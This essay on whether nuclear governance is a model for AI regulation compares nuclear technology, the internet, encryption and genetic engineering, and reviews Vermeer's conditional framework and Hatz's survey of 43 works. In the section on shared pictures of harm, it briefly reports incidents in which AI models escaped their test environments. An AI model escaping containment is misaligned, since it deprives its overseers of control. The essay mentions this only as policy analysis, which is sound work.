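| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
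| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The "no" for dual use in genetic engineering looks odd, since a modified microbe could be a weapon. Vermeer explains that the column describes policy at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, when scientists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The table has no column for AI, because he thinks the answers depend on how AI develops and may differ from one kind of AI to another. He sets out three possibilities:

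- If AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, then elements of nuclear governance may help. An agency like the IAEA could work if governments agreed on which risks to prevent.
- If AI poses minimal risks, the internet is a better guide. The US government paid for much of the early research and then largely left standards to engineers. Those engineers could refuse the government too, and once declined to change their protocols to make lawful surveillance easier.
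- If AI is cheap to develop but poses substantial risks, governments may be tempted to impose aggressive controls, and the history of encryption is a warning against doing so. Vermeer suggests looking at genetic engineering instead.

Genetic engineering is only partly an encouraging example. In the 1970s leading scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks, and everyone did. About 140 people then met at Asilomar and agreed on how to continue. In 2018, however, a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first babies with edited genomes, in violation of his country's regulations. Other researchers had known and had not stopped him. Vermeer attributes the early success partly to a small community that discussed narrow technical questions, and neither condition holds for AI development. He notes that even many of the people who signed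 a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments ignored it.

His conditional approach shows which facts would change the recommendation, but a single model can fit two of the possibilities at once. Training Kimi K3 took scarce resources, so its development resembled the nuclear case. After Moonshot published the weights, anyone could rent enough chips to run it, which is much closer to the encryption case. A government that waited to see which kind of technology AI became could miss its chance to act on a particular model.

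Vermeer also stresses that Hiroshima and later nuclear tests gave governments a shared picture of what they wanted to avoid. Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea*, a Romanian account of a Foreign Affairs analysis, makes the same point about AI. The recent incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments are remote from most people's lives and have not yet caused large-scale damage, so according to the analysis they are unlikely to produce lasting political pressure.

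### Forty-three works on the nuclear comparison

Critics of the nuclear comparison usually list differences between AI and nuclear technology. Hatz thinks that this often misses how researchers use the comparison. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or regulation to make recommendations about AI, and found 43. She grouped them by subject into early attempts to control a new technology, international strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Her main finding is that researchers use the comparison for several purposes that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike.

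One use of an analogy is to supply concepts, such as the logic of deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang adapted. Kluth uses Cold War game theory this way in a newspaper column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, where he likens the AI race to Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. He can make this comparison without claiming that an AI model is like a warhead.

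Comparing AI with nuclear technology can also provide warnings, since a failed nuclear policy can be as instructive as a successful one. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, studied the Manhattan Project and found that Soviet spies got through even the security at Los Alamos. He concluded that AI developers cannot safely put off safety work until just before they build very powerful systems, because rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for it.

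The nuclear comparison also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Someone who proposes international control of AI chips can point out that the American government proposed something as radical for atomic energy in 1946, though that plan failed.

Hatz's method probably favours her conclusion. She excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, and works that discussed the comparison without engaging enough with a nuclear case, so an article concluding that nuclear history holds no lessons for AI would tend to fall outside the 43. The review is good evidence that researchers use the comparison in several ways, but weaker evidence that their recommendations are sound.

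Some recent writers have moved away from treaties and inspectors. Gibbons focuses on who makes the decision. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others might use to harm millions of people. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), a podcast episode, LaRoche and Panda argue that it is more urgent to govern AI at home before aiming for international frameworks.

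### What a comparison can establish

People who call for an IAEA for AI usually argue that AI shares certain features with nuclear technology, and that inspections should work for AI because they worked there. This follows only if the shared features explain why inspections worked. Other factors besides inspections also kept states from building a bomb. Nobody can observe a Cold War without the IAEA to see how much the agency contributed, and Hatz finds that several authors acknowledge this limit on their own lessons. The Digi24 account adds that the comparison can make the nuclear system look more successful than it has been.

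A single case is more useful for refuting a sweeping claim than for predicting an outcome. Many non-nuclear states have let foreign inspectors into sensitive plants for decades, so it is wrong to say that states will never do so. It is also wrong to say that export controls on software cannot harm the country that imposes them, because American controls on encryption left American websites vulnerable as late as 2015. Each example removes a reason for thinking that the outcome for AI is obvious, though neither shows what that outcome will be.

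Differences need as much scrutiny as similarities, because any two technologies differ in some way. A critic of an analogy has to show that a difference would stop the proposed measure from working. For example, AI models are software, which is a strong objection to a plan for recalling published weights but has little bearing on a plan for counting chips.

The numbers that a rule for AI would need cannot come from history either. The IAEA could settle on 8 kg of plutonium because physicists knew roughly how much a bomb required. Regulators have set thresholds for AI at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP without comparable knowledge of what a model trained with that much compute can do, and they can get that knowledge only by testing the models.
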